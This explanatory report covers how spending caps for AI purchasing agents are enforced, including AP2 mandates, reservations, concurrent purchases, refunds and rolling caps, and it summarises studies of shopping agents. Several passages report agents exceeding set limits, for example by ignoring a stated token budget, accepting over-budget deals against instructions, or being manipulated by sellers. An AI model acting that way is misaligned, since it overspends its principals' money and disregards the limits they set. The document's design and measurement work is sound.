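Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, which let people log in without a password. The alliance announced this on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The alliance said that members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group.

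Neither design is a finished standard yet. The FIDO Alliance says in *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* that it will evaluate both and develop them further. Companies that build on version 0.2 of AP2 should therefore expect changes. To allow for these, every type of mandate in AP2 has a version number that software must match exactly.

The move should make the same format easier for competitors to adopt. Nawrocki points out that it also keeps Google deeply involved in a field where it has a commercial interest. Mastercard and Visa have a commercial interest too, since they would gain if agents kept paying by card.

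A single standard still seems far off. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the two card networks and Ant International, a payments company, were working in September to make their protocols compatible. EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, has asked for comments on its own draft framework.

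FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was also cautious that month. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he said the basic question of who is behind a transaction started by an agent, and how anyone could confirm that, was unresolved.

Agents already make real purchases, but there is much less evidence that signed mandates control those purchases. AP2's documentation in August included working code for unattended purchases, but the samples use mock payment services and move no real money. It also described delegating purchases to agents as something users would do in the near future.

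Visa is further along. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July 2026. These transactions were not necessarily unattended, because Visa's instructions can also cover purchases that the customer chooses in person.

Birch also cites early results from Meta's shopping agent, Muse, an app that ten million people in the US downloaded in 40 days. Meta reported in October that shopping was Muse's most common use and that purchases averaged more than $200. The average Muse purchase would therefore exceed the office agent's cap and be more than double the amount at which that agent has to ask a human.

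## Caps on total spending and the problem of keeping count

A program can enforce a per-purchase cap by comparing each price with the cap. An $84 cartridge is within a $200 cap regardless of earlier purchases. Enforcing an aggregate cap also requires a correct total of what the agent has already spent, which may include purchases at other shops, with other cards or through other agents.

### Who keeps the sum

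AP2 lets a user put a budget in an open mandate that the agent may use more than once. A payment passes if

amounts in earlier closed mandates + new amount ≤ maximum

Suppose the office manager signs an open mandate with a $1,000 budget, and the agent has closed mandates for $84, $60 and $95 under it. A new $90 order brings the total to $329 and passes.

The formula contains no time period, so the $1,000 has to last for the life of the mandate, and the office would need a new mandate each month. AP2 also has a recurrence setting with options such as "monthly", but this controls the gap between payments. An agent with the monthly setting could make only one payment a month, so the office agent would need "on demand" instead.

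AP2 requires companies that check the budget to track the total, but it doesn't say which company should keep it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors all check payment mandates, and each sees different payments:

| Who keeps the sum | Payments included | Payments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's payment processor | Purchases at shops it serves | Purchases at other shops |
| Card issuer | Charges to its own cards | Other banks' cards, separate wallets |
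| Credential provider | Payments for which it releases the card details | Payments through other providers |
| Card network | Charges on its own network | Other networks, bank transfers, stablecoins |
| The firm's payment software | Everything the agent pays through it | A thief's use of a copied card number |

If two of these companies each count spending separately, the agent can spend $1,000 through each. Signing the permission doesn't prevent this. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that a signed permission states what an agent may do, but two agents can hold copies of it when only enough money is left for one of them.

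A small office's own payment software is probably the best place to keep count of total spending, because it can cover several cards and wallets. The office still needs the issuer's cap as protection against theft.

### EMVCo's proposed shared record

EMVCo (2026) proposed a shared record in a draft framework on September 1. Its "Intent Services" would let payment companies register what a consumer has allowed, look it up, and update its status before, during and after a payment. EMVCo designed them for permissions that last beyond one purchase, including cumulative budgets. They would complement signed records such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which can prove what the consumer allowed but not how much of the budget is left.

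PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three purchases come to $250, a fourth purchase of $60 exceeds the limit. The card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, so neither the shop nor the card issuer has a reason to stop the payment unless it can look up the month's total.

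The consultation closed on September 30. Two days later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described the services as proposed. EMVCo had scheduled a board of advisors meeting for October and a technical meeting for November, but it does not appear to have published a revised draft or a specification by early December.

Even a finished specification would not require companies to adopt Intent Services. The framework covers only card payments, so an agent with a card and a stablecoin wallet would still have two separate spending totals. EMVCo's announcement also doesn't settle who would run the services.

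### Two purchases at the same moment

A single, complete record can still fail if two purchases arrive together. Suppose the office agent has spent $800 this month and has $200 left. It requests a desk lamp and a keyboard at $150 each, and the manager has approved both.

| Step | What the software does | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total for the lamp | $800 |
| 2 | Reads the total for the keyboard | $800 |
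| 3 | Approves the lamp, because $800 + $150 = $950 | $800 |
| 4 | Approves the keyboard, because $800 + $150 = $950 | $800 |
| 5 | Pays for the lamp and adds $150 | $950 |
| 6 | Pays for the keyboard and adds $150 | $1,100 |

Both checks were correct when the software made them, but the month's total is $100 over the cap. If the software saves the $950 total it calculated in each check, instead of adding each $150 purchase to the current total, it will also hide the error, because the record will show $950 after the agent has spent $1,100.

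AP2's budget rule does not prevent this. Under the rule, the company adds the amount to the total after approving the payment, but it need not check and add in a single step. The lag in Stripe's monthly card totals creates a similar weakness.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the error with computing costs. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call to a language model that cost 23. Each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. While the first agent waited for its answer, the other two checked the budget, which still showed 60 units. In each of the 30 trials, the three agents spent a total of 69 units.

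Khan then made each agent reserve its estimated cost before the call, with a lock so that only one agent could do this at a time. None of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the error works but not how often it happens in practice. Khan also found the pattern in 11 of 110 entries in a catalog of budget failures and missing budget controls from public software projects.

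With a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's more elaborate software. This error also won't occur if an office's agent finishes each purchase before starting the next. But an agent that retries a slow checkout or passes work to other agents may easily have two payments under way at once.

### Reserving the money before paying

The repair is a reservation, an amount that the software sets aside from the budget when a purchase starts, so that no other purchase can use it. The budget check then becomes

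spent + reserved + new amount ≤ cap

Brokers count customers' open orders for the same reason. For the office agent, a purchase would go through these steps:

1. **Check and reserve.** The software does both in one operation and handles one request at a time. The lamp passes, because $800 + $0 + $150 = $950, and the software reserves $150. The keyboard then fails, because $800 + $150 + $150 = $1,100.
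2. **Pay.** The software gives the purchase a number and sends the payment. If it has to retry, it uses the same number, so that it doesn't reserve or pay twice.
3. **Settle.** When the shop collects the money, the software replaces the reservation with the final amount. If the lamp cost only $140, the other $10 becomes available again.
4. **Release.** If the payment definitely fails, for example because the issuer declines it, the software returns the full $150 to the budget.
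5. **Expire.** If the agent abandons the purchase, the reservation ends once no payment can result from it.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, separates an early check from a reservation. The early check can reject a purchase that is clearly too expensive, but only the reservation sets money aside. If a developer relies on the early check alone, simultaneous purchases can each pass it and together exceed the cap.

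Reservations can block spending that would have fit under the cap. In Khan's experiment, each agent reserved 31 units for a call that used 23. Two reservations would have taken 62 units, so only one agent could go ahead, although two calls would have used just 46. This is less of a problem for purchases, because the agent usually knows the price before it pays. The main exceptions are tips, fuel and hotel extras.

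*AESP* (Wang, 2026) applies reservations to agents that pay with digital currency. AESP is a set of rules and software that stands between the agent and the key that signs its payments. The software makes eight checks, including the amount, the recipient and the time of day. The budget check comes last and reserves the money in the same step, so no other request can come in between. If a check fails, the request goes to a human.

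AESP counts money as spent as soon as it gives the agent a signed payment, because the agent could send that payment at any time. It releases the reservation only if the signing fails. If the agent never sends a signed $150 payment, that $150 stays unavailable until the budget period ends.

AESP keeps a separate budget for each currency and doesn't convert between them. A firm that allows its agent 1,000 units a month of each of two dollar stablecoins has therefore allowed about $2,000 a month. Wang has released the software with 208 tests but has not yet published measurements of how well it blocks unauthorized payments. The design depends on the agent having no other way to use the signing key.

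### A missing reply does not mean that a payment failed

Expiry is the most dangerous of the five steps. Suppose the agent orders the $150 lamp and the shop's reply never arrives. After ten minutes the software treats the payment as failed and releases the reservation. The agent spends the money on the keyboard. Then the payment for the lamp goes through, and the total reaches $1,100 again.

Waiting longer before releasing reserved money makes it less likely that the payment will go through afterwards, but doesn't rule it out. Zhu and Wang explain that the waiting software can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. It can safely release the money only if the company handling the payment confirms that the payment did not go through and that the company will refuse it if it arrives later. Otherwise, the software has to keep the money reserved or count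 it as spent. *Agent libOS* counts the full reserved amount as spent when the result is unclear and it has no better figure.

Pausing the agent doesn't help either. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. The reply doesn't arrive, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may already have gone through, or it may still be waiting at the payment provider and go through minutes later.

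Before it closes the books, the business needs to know whether any more payments can happen and which payments did happen. TrustBound answers both questions with a trusted payment service that follows three rules:

- It records each payment before giving anyone permission to make it.
- When the business wants to stop, it blocks new payments, which fixes the list of payments it has to check.
- It treats the list as closed only when every payment on it has either gone through or become impossible, and it knows which.

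Nandi and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that these rules give a complete account of the payments. The proof assumes that the agent cannot pay by any other route and that the provider reports outcomes truthfully. They also tested a working version of the service with simulated agents and a simulated provider. The agents sent between 8 and 24 requests for the same eight payments, and the service tried to collect each payment exactly once, however often the agent asked.

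The tests exposed a subtle error. One part of the service checked a payment's status with the provider and then paused. A second part checked later and recorded that the payment had finished. When the first part then tried to record its older status, the service treated the two statuses as a contradiction that it couldn't resolve. Nandi and colleagues fixed this by making the service finish each check before starting the next, or discard out-of-date answers.

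TrustBound treats spending allowances just as cautiously. If a $300 allowance from a $500 trip budget is in use when the business withdraws it, the full $300 stays reserved, because the agent may have spent some of it. The software can't automatically recover the unspent part. It releases an allowance in full only if nobody had started using it. Nandi and colleagues' proof covers individual payments but not totals, so it doesn't guarantee that total spending stays within a budget.

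### When a card reservation ends

A card authorization is also a reservation. The issuer sets the money aside until the shop collects it, cancels the payment or lets the authorization expire. The firm's own software should keep its reservation at least as long, but rules vary on how long an authorization lasts. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) compares the rules that Stripe and Adyen publish for the shops whose payments they process.

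For an online Visa payment, Stripe gives the shop 7 days to collect the money and Adyen gives it 10. Suppose an agent makes a $150 purchase from a shop that uses Adyen, and the shop collects the money on day 9. If the firm's software always releases money reserved against the cap after 7 days, the agent can spend the same $150 again before the shop collects it.

Stripe and Adyen also differ in how they handle orders that arrive in several parcels. If a shop collects $90 of a $150 order, Stripe's standard settings release the remaining $60 automatically. Adyen can let a shop collect in several parts, in which case the $60 stays reserved until the shop cancels it or it expires. The firm's software should therefore allow for further charges after the first.

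Stripe also lets some shops collect more than the authorized amount, generally up to 15% more and up to 30% in some lines of business. If an agent with a monthly budget of $1,000 has spent $850 and reserves $150, the budget is full. A 15% increase would bring the final charge to $172.50 and the month's total to $1,022.50. For shops like these, the software could reserve $172.50 from the start. Sharma relied on the companies' published rules and had no access to their test systems, so the actual systems may behave differently.

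### Calendar months and rolling periods

The office agent's cap of $1,000 per calendar month allows it to spend $2,000 within two days. It can place ten orders of $100 on January 31 and ten more on February 1, all without human approval.

A rolling cap prevents this. Before each purchase, the software adds up everything from the past 30 days:

| | Calendar-month cap | Rolling 30-day cap |
|---|---|---|
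| $1,000 on January 31 | Passes | Passes |
| $1,000 on February 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Most the agent can spend in two days | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Most it can spend from January to December | $12,000 | $13,000 |

The rolling cap allows slightly more spending over a year, because 13 purchases at the full cap, spaced 30 days apart, can fit within that time. Its advantage is that it limits bursts of spending.

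A rolling cap is harder to follow, because the money becomes available again in pieces. If the agent spends $400 on January 10 and $600 on January 25, it can spend the $400 again on February 9 and the $600 on February 24. The manager can't work out the remaining budget without a list of dates. A calendar-month cap also matches the firm's accounts and requires the software to store only one total.

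The firm can combine the two by using both a monthly cap of $1,000 and a rolling seven-day cap of $400. The agent can then spend at most $400 in any seven days, including those that span the end of a month. But someone has to raise the limit in a week when the office needs $500 of supplies.

Wang's AESP combines limits over different periods, including rolling limits for 24 hours and seven days. In the list of settings, the monthly limit covers a calendar month, but elsewhere it is described as rolling. A firm would need to check which the software uses, because the choice could change how much an agent can spend by a full month's budget. Wang acknowledges that even with a daily limit, an attacker could spend the whole day's budget within seconds of 9 a.m. if that is when payments are first allowed.

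A purchase also has to count toward the right month. If the agent orders a lamp on January 31 and the shop collects the money on February 2, the software should count the purchase in January, when it reserved the money. If the monthly reset deletes that reservation and the software doesn't count the charge when it arrives, the lamp won't be included in either month's total.

### Splitting a budget among agents

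A firm may use several agents, and an agent may hand part of its work to others. If the firm gives five agents separate caps of $1,000 a month, together they can spend $5,000 a month. Splitting one $1,000 budget into five parts of $200 keeps the total at $1,000. When one agent gives money to another, the same amount has to be deducted from the first agent's budget.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies this rule in a software library that controls which actions an agent may take at each stage of a task. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so an agent with $1,000 that hands over $300 keeps $700. An agent with a limited budget can't give another agent an unlimited one.

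Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $1,000 could hand over −$500 and end up with $1,500, because 1,000 − (−500) = 1,500. The software that ran the agents also let them continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in version 0.0.4. Concordat still can't determine costs itself, so the developer has to report each dollar amount to it.

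TrustBound's spending record also rejects negative amounts and amounts that aren't whole numbers. A firm can easily test both rules, for example by trying to hand over −$1 and confirming that the software refuses.

AESP applies the rule to hierarchies of agents up to five levels deep. Each agent's limits come out of the remaining budget of the agent above it, so the whole group can't spend more than the first agent's limit. A human also has to sign the permission for each new agent, which prevents an agent from creating helpers to get around its own cap.

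The main disadvantage of splitting the budget is that one agent can't use money another hasn't spent. Suppose each of the five agents has $200, and the one that buys toner has spent $150. It can't buy an $84 cartridge even if the other four have spent nothing. In an extreme case from Khan's experiment, three agents split a budget of 60 units. Each got 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none did any work. With a budget of 100, each got 33 and all three finished, at a total cost of 69.

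Software can move unused money between agents, but each transfer creates a new chance to count it twice. In Zhu and Wang's design, the money leaves the first agent's budget before it enters the second's, and neither agent can spend it during the transfer. Each transfer has its own number, so a message that arrives twice adds the money only once. If the connection fails halfway, the money may be unavailable for some time. Zhu and Wang tested the design with simulated failures, not with real payments.

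The alternative is a single budget shared by all the agents, with money reserved for each purchase. No money is stuck with an agent that doesn't need it, but every agent has to reach the shared record before it can buy anything. If two agents lose contact and each keeps a copy of the balance, both can spend the last $100. Zhu and Wang prove that no design avoids this choice. Agents that must buy while out of contact need their own shares in advance. A small office whose agents all use the same payment software will probably do better with a shared budget.

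### Refunds and failed payments

The software should record a refund as a new event and keep the original purchase on record. Suppose the agent accidentally buys the $150 lamp twice, taking the month's total to $1,100. A refund brings the total back to $950, but the agent still exceeded the cap, and nobody will notice that if the record shows only the final $950. Zhu and Wang warn that a refund can also fail, cost money or cover only part of the loss.

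The firm also has to decide whether a refund gives the agent more to spend. AP2's budget rule adds up approved amounts and doesn't mention refunds, so a firm that follows it literally will never add refunded money back to the budget. This is safe, but if the firm returns a faulty $200 chair, the agent still loses a fifth of its budget for the month.

A sensible compromise is to restore the money only after the refund arrives, and only to the budget for the month of the original purchase. If the agent buys a $150 lamp in January and the office returns it in February, adding the refund to February's budget would let the agent spend $1,150 that month instead of $1,000. If January's budget has already closed, the refund is recorded in the accounts but doesn't increase what the agent may spend.

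Failed payments need similar care because closed mandates count toward the budget under AP2's rule, and the agent closes a mandate before the payment goes through. If the issuer then declines the payment, the order might still use up part of the budget. The company that keeps the total could use AP2's payment receipts, which show whether a payment succeeded or failed, to remove failed payments, but the budget rule doesn't require this.

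### Changing a limit without resetting the count

A firm that raises a limit mid-month may accidentally give the agent a new budget. Dakota's *Amend a mandate* describes how this happened on the company's payments platform, which handles stablecoins. Customers couldn't edit a spending mandate, so they had to cancel it and create another, which started with nothing spent.

Dakota now offers a way to change the limit and keep the count, in an early test version. Its documentation gives the example of an agent that has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 when the customer raises the limit to 20,000:

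| | Cancel and create a new mandate | Change the existing mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Spent before the change | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Available after the change | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| Most the agent can spend that month | 29,000 | 20,000 |

A change to the limits in a mandate needs a signature from someone other than the person or agent that spends under the mandate. The signature covers the new limits and the version number, so nobody can reuse it to make the same change later.

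Dakota's customers can't change the period of a cap, for example from monthly to weekly, without cancelling the mandate and starting a new one. This resets the count, so a firm that requires it should subtract what the agent has already spent from the new mandate's first limit.

Adding sellers can also raise the total. If a mandate allows $1,000 a month for each seller and has no overall limit, adding a second seller doubles what the agent can spend. Dakota therefore refuses to add a seller unless the mandate also limits the total amount or the number of payments. Replacing one seller with another counts as adding one, because the new seller starts with an unused budget.

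Lowering a limit can also stop an agent's spending entirely. If the office agent has spent $700 and the manager reduces the cap from $1,000 to $600, the agent can't buy anything until the next month. Dakota advises developers to tell users this, because a person who asks for a lower limit may not realize that it will stop all payments.

### The most a firm can lose

A firm can estimate its worst case before it gives an agent any money:

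worst-case loss = credentials × cap per period × periods before detection

A credential is anything that can be used to pay, such as a card number, a payment token or a wallet key. Credentials that share one cap count as one. The periods counted are those in which someone could misuse the credential, even for part of the period, before the firm notices and stops the misuse.

| Situation | Credentials | Monthly cap | Months | Worst-case loss |
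|---|---|---|---|---|
| One card, noticed in the same month | 1 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| One card, misused from January 31 and noticed on February 1 | 1 | $1,000 | 2 | $2,000 |
| Five cards with separate caps, noticed in the third month | 5 | $1,000 | 3 | $15,000 |
| Five cards with one shared cap, noticed in the third month | 1 | $1,000 | 3 | $3,000 |

The formula assumes that the firm loses everything it spends, so refunds and successful disputes would reduce the loss. It also assumes that the count is right. Simultaneous purchases, reservations that expire too early and final charges above the approved amount can increase the loss. Payments still in progress when the firm stops the agent don't add to the loss, as long as the software has reserved the money for them.

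Checking the account more often helps only if the cap's period is short enough. If the manager reviews the office agent's spending every Monday, a thief could take the full $1,000 monthly cap in the first hour, or $2,000 if a new month starts before the review. With a cap of $250 per calendar week and the same Monday review, the thief could take at most $500, even if a new week starts before the review.

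## What caps cost, and the bad purchases they let through

A cap that works as intended can still block a purchase the user needs, and it lets through any bad purchase that is small enough. Researchers have measured both problems, though mostly in simulations and often with old models.

### Useful requests that a budget blocks

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested a spending policy for agents that pay for online data per request. Each request cost $10, and the policy capped spending at $10 per request and $100 per day. The payments were simulated, and a script sent the requests, so no language model chose what to buy.

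The researchers ran six scenarios with and without the policy:

| Scenario | Requests per run | Spent without the policy | Spent with the policy | Success rate with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
| Reusing a spent payment token | 10 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Using an invalid token | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Waiting before using a token | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
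| Sending the same payment twice | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Total or average | | $550 | $400 | 52.8% |

The policy cut spending by 27.3%, but $100 of the $150 saving came from blocking half the requests in normal use. Nothing in the experiment suggests those requests were wasteful. The percentage also depends on how many requests the script sent. With 10 normal requests per run instead of 20, the policy would have saved $50 out of $450, or 11%.

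The 52.8% success rate is the average of all six scenarios, including two attacks that should fail, although Uddin and colleagues describe it as the rate for legitimate requests. Without the policy, the average was 66.7%.

Whether a blocked purchase is a gain depends on what it was worth to the user:

gain from blocking = price − value to the user

Blocking the office agent from buying an $84 toner cartridge saves the firm $84 if nobody needs the cartridge, but costs it $36 if the office has run out of toner and would have to spend $120 at a copy shop instead.

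A budget doesn't distinguish between these cases. Uddin and colleagues describe an ideal system that would choose the most valuable set of requests the budget can cover, but theirs accepts requests in order of arrival until the money runs out. The office agent's monthly cap works the same way. If the agent wastes $40 on the 3rd, it may be unable to buy paper everyone needs on the 29th.

Checking the limits added almost no time. In normal use, the average request took 107 milliseconds without the policy and 87 with it, because blocked requests ended early.

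### Enforcing a budget and telling the agent about it

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured how a binding limit affects an agent's work, though the limit was on computing tokens rather than purchases. Agents had to repair short programs, and a separate test checked whether each repair worked.

The main experiment used 136 programs and a budget large enough for about two attempts at each. Some agents received a sentence stating the budget. Others received a placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length, which described the task as one of a batch. The placebo shows whether the information about the budget matters or whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. Each row below covers 544 runs:

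| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Budget enforced, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the budget cut the cost of each solved task to about a twelfth, but the share of tasks the agents solved fell by 20 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task. In a smaller set of programs, the success rate rose from 63.0% with a budget for one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

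Telling the agent about the enforced budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points, while a placebo, an unrelated sentence, raised it by 7.2 points. The difference may be due to chance, but the results rule out any sizable benefit from stating the budget over the placebo.

When the budget was stated but not enforced, the agents mostly ignored it. They used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the budget of 1,532. This is further evidence for hard limits over advisory ones.

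The result may not fully apply to shopping. The study used fairly small open models. Also, an agent can usually see a price before it pays, but it can't easily predict how many tokens a task will take. A purchasing agent may therefore make better use of a stated budget.

A spending cap also gives an agent more reason to plan, because running out of budget halfway can leave the user with an incomplete, useless order. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes a user who wanted seven kinds of furniture for at most $1,000 in total. A browser agent picked items one by one until it went over budget and then stopped, so some kinds were missing even though cheaper choices would have covered everything.

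Ordinary code can solve this problem. With three candidates for each of the seven kinds, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations. A program can add up the price of each combination and choose the best-rated one that costs no more than $1,000.

### How often agents exceed a stated budget

Agents rarely exceed a budget when the task is simple and the prices are clear. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested shopping agents in a mock online shop called ACES (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). In one test, the agent had to choose a product within a budget, such as a fitness watch for at most $25, and only one of the eight products it saw fit that budget. Six of the seven models never failed, and the seventh failed 4% of the time.

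Agents make more mistakes when they have to negotiate. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. They gave each buyer a budget and instructed it to reject any price above that. Buyers agreed to over-budget deals in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. All the overruns happened when the budget was below the retail price.

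Orders for more than one product are harder still. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that combined several products with coupons. When the user set a maximum, 85% of the agents' answers stayed within it. Only 49% fell within the intended range when the user asked for a total "around" some amount, and in many of the misses the agent spent too little. An office manager who wants a limit is therefore better off writing "at most $100" than "around $100".

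Sometimes the agent can't tell what a purchase will cost in full. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a resort whose booking page gives a nightly rate but doesn't mention tax, so an agent can't work out whether a three-night stay fits its budget. If checkout shows the full price, the payment software can still compare it with the cap.

A hard cap would stop all these overruns at payment, but a generous budget can make an agent pay more. In the bargaining experiment, buyers with the largest budgets, 20% above the retail price, sometimes paid more than retail, often after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it.

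Buyers with small budgets also won larger discounts. The gap between the best and worst average discounts was nearly nine percentage points. Part of the gap is probably automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can only accept a low price. But Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with more money tended to accept the first price that fit their budget. The office could therefore tell its agent to pay about $84 for a cartridge and let the payment software enforce the $200 cap.

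### Bad purchases within the budget

A cap limits the size of a loss but doesn't prevent bad purchases below the limit. In another test in the mock shop, all eight products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 10%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose a more expensive product 32.5% of the time and GPT-4o 6.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Some models didn't detect the difference. Others detected it but dismissed the lower price as a display error or chose the "standard" price.

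A product's position on the page had a larger effect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* estimates that a seller who moved from the second row to the top row could raise its price by 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, and still be as likely to win the sale. Even a 17% increase could raise the price of an $84 cartridge to $98, which is within all the office agent's limits.

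Newer models do better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but a product's position still affects their choices. Besbes and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that position affected each model differently. This makes it hard for users to predict which positions an agent will favor, and sellers can't count on one position being best for every agent.

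Agents may also stop looking too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses represented by other agents. The buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business.

The researchers measured the benefit of each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the usual price, or at zero if the purchase didn't meet every requirement. For a meal that usually costs $20, a correct order at $18 has a benefit of $22, and a wrong order at the same price has a loss of $18. Because both orders have the same price, a spending cap would either allow both or block both.

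Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Businesses could also manipulate some models into buying from them, though this largely failed with others.

Two experiments by Anthropic, which develops Claude, involved real goods. In one, *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. The shop's steepest loss in the first phase came after it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Anthropic found that the model had quoted prices without researching them. The shop may have paid a fair price for the cubes, so comparing suppliers might not have prevented the loss.

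In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave the agents of 69 employees $100 each to spend on other employees' belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them. One agent had worked out what its user liked but hadn't been told what he owned, and it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. On average, the stronger model paid $2.45 less for the same item, a sizable difference when the average price was about $20. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. People may therefore take a long time to notice that an agent is overpaying by a few dollars.

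None of these studies gives a reliable rate of bad purchases for today's agents. Most used models from 2025, and Anthropic's volunteers were its own employees. Visa's November 2026 benchmark is more recent, but not every failure in it was a bad purchase.

### A $40 mistake every week

Suppose the office agent orders $40 of labels every Monday for a label printer that the office no longer owns. Each order is below the $100 confirmation threshold and the $200 per-purchase cap. The orders come to at most $200 in a month, well below the $1,000 monthly cap. Over a year, the firm wastes:

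52 × $40 = $2,080

That is more than twice the monthly cap and more than ten times the largest purchase the agent can make. The caps limit the loss to $12,000 a year, but that is the most the agent can spend in total.

Lowering the monthly cap wouldn't solve the problem. If the office needs $600 of supplies each month and the manager lowers the cap to that amount, the agent may still buy the labels every Monday. The cap would then block purchases at the end of the month, whether or not the office needs them. A confirmation threshold below $40 would catch the labels, but the agent would also have to ask about many routine purchases.

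The loss depends mostly on how soon someone notices:

| Time until someone notices | Orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | $40 |
| 4 weeks | 4 | $160 |
| 13 weeks | 13 | $520 |
| 52 weeks | 52 | $2,080 |

### Controls on what the agent buys

To stop purchases like the labels, the firm needs controls that look at more than the amount:

| Control | What it checks | Would it catch the labels? |
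|---|---|---|
| Merchant list | Whether the firm has approved the shop | No, if they come from the usual supplier |
| Item list | Whether the firm has approved the product | Yes, if someone removed them from the list along with the printer |
| Price comparison | Whether the price is reasonable | No, if $40 is the normal price |
| Unusual-pattern alert | Whether the amount, seller or frequency has changed | Perhaps in the first few weeks |
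| Statement review | Whether past purchases made sense | Yes, if the reviewer knows the printer is gone |

**Merchant lists** stop the agent from buying from unknown sellers, and they may also help it choose. In the simulated market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when given only the three best-matching businesses. A firm's own list will be less precise because nobody can match it to every purchase in advance. It can also exclude a cheaper new shop, so someone should review it from time to time.

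**Item lists** are stricter. The office might approve 30 product numbers and set a maximum quantity for each, such as two cartridges a month. The agent would have to ask before buying anything else. This suits supplies the office buys regularly, but would be a nuisance for an agent that mostly buys different things. The list also needs to account for what the office already has, or the agent may repeat the snowboard mistake.

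Ordinary code should handle **price comparison** wherever possible. Once the agent has found several offers for the same product number, a program can add delivery and tax and pick the cheapest, regardless of where each offer appears on the page. The program should collect the prices itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

Comparing each price only with the last one paid can let small increases add up to a large one. If the firm blocks increases of more than 25%, a $40 item can rise by 20% five times and reach $99.53 without triggering the block or the $100 threshold. Comparing prices with a fixed reference price that only a person can change would prevent this.

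In the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic required the agent to check prices and delivery times before giving customers a quote, and counted this among its most useful changes. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. But the company also introduced newer models and better tools, so the improvement wasn't due to the checks alone. The agent could not pay by itself and had to ask a human before each purchase.

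A second AI agent, which Anthropic put in charge of the shop, was less useful as a check. It approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

**Unusual-pattern alerts** work best against sudden changes, such as a new seller or three orders for the same product in a week. They are weaker against a steady mistake. If the software learns what is normal from past purchases, it will soon treat the weekly labels as normal. A fixed rule avoids this. For example, the office could get an alert whenever the agent buys a product three times in 30 days without a new request from a person. It would have to exempt products it does use every week, such as milk.

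Reviewing card statements can catch mistakes that all the automatic checks miss, but a statement usually shows only the shop and the amount. The reviewer also needs the product, the quantity and the request that led to the purchase. The firm's payment software can record these when the agent places the order.

The manager doesn't have to check everything. If the software picks one purchase in five at random, the chance that it never picks the labels in 13 weeks is:

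0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%

On average, the labels would come up for review after five orders, when the firm had wasted $200. The review helps only if the manager asks whether anyone still uses the labels.

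## When a purchase must wait for a human

A purchase above a cap fails, while one above a confirmation threshold waits for a manager to approve or reject it. Each review takes up the manager's time, even if the purchase is a good one, so the firm has to decide which purchases are worth checking.

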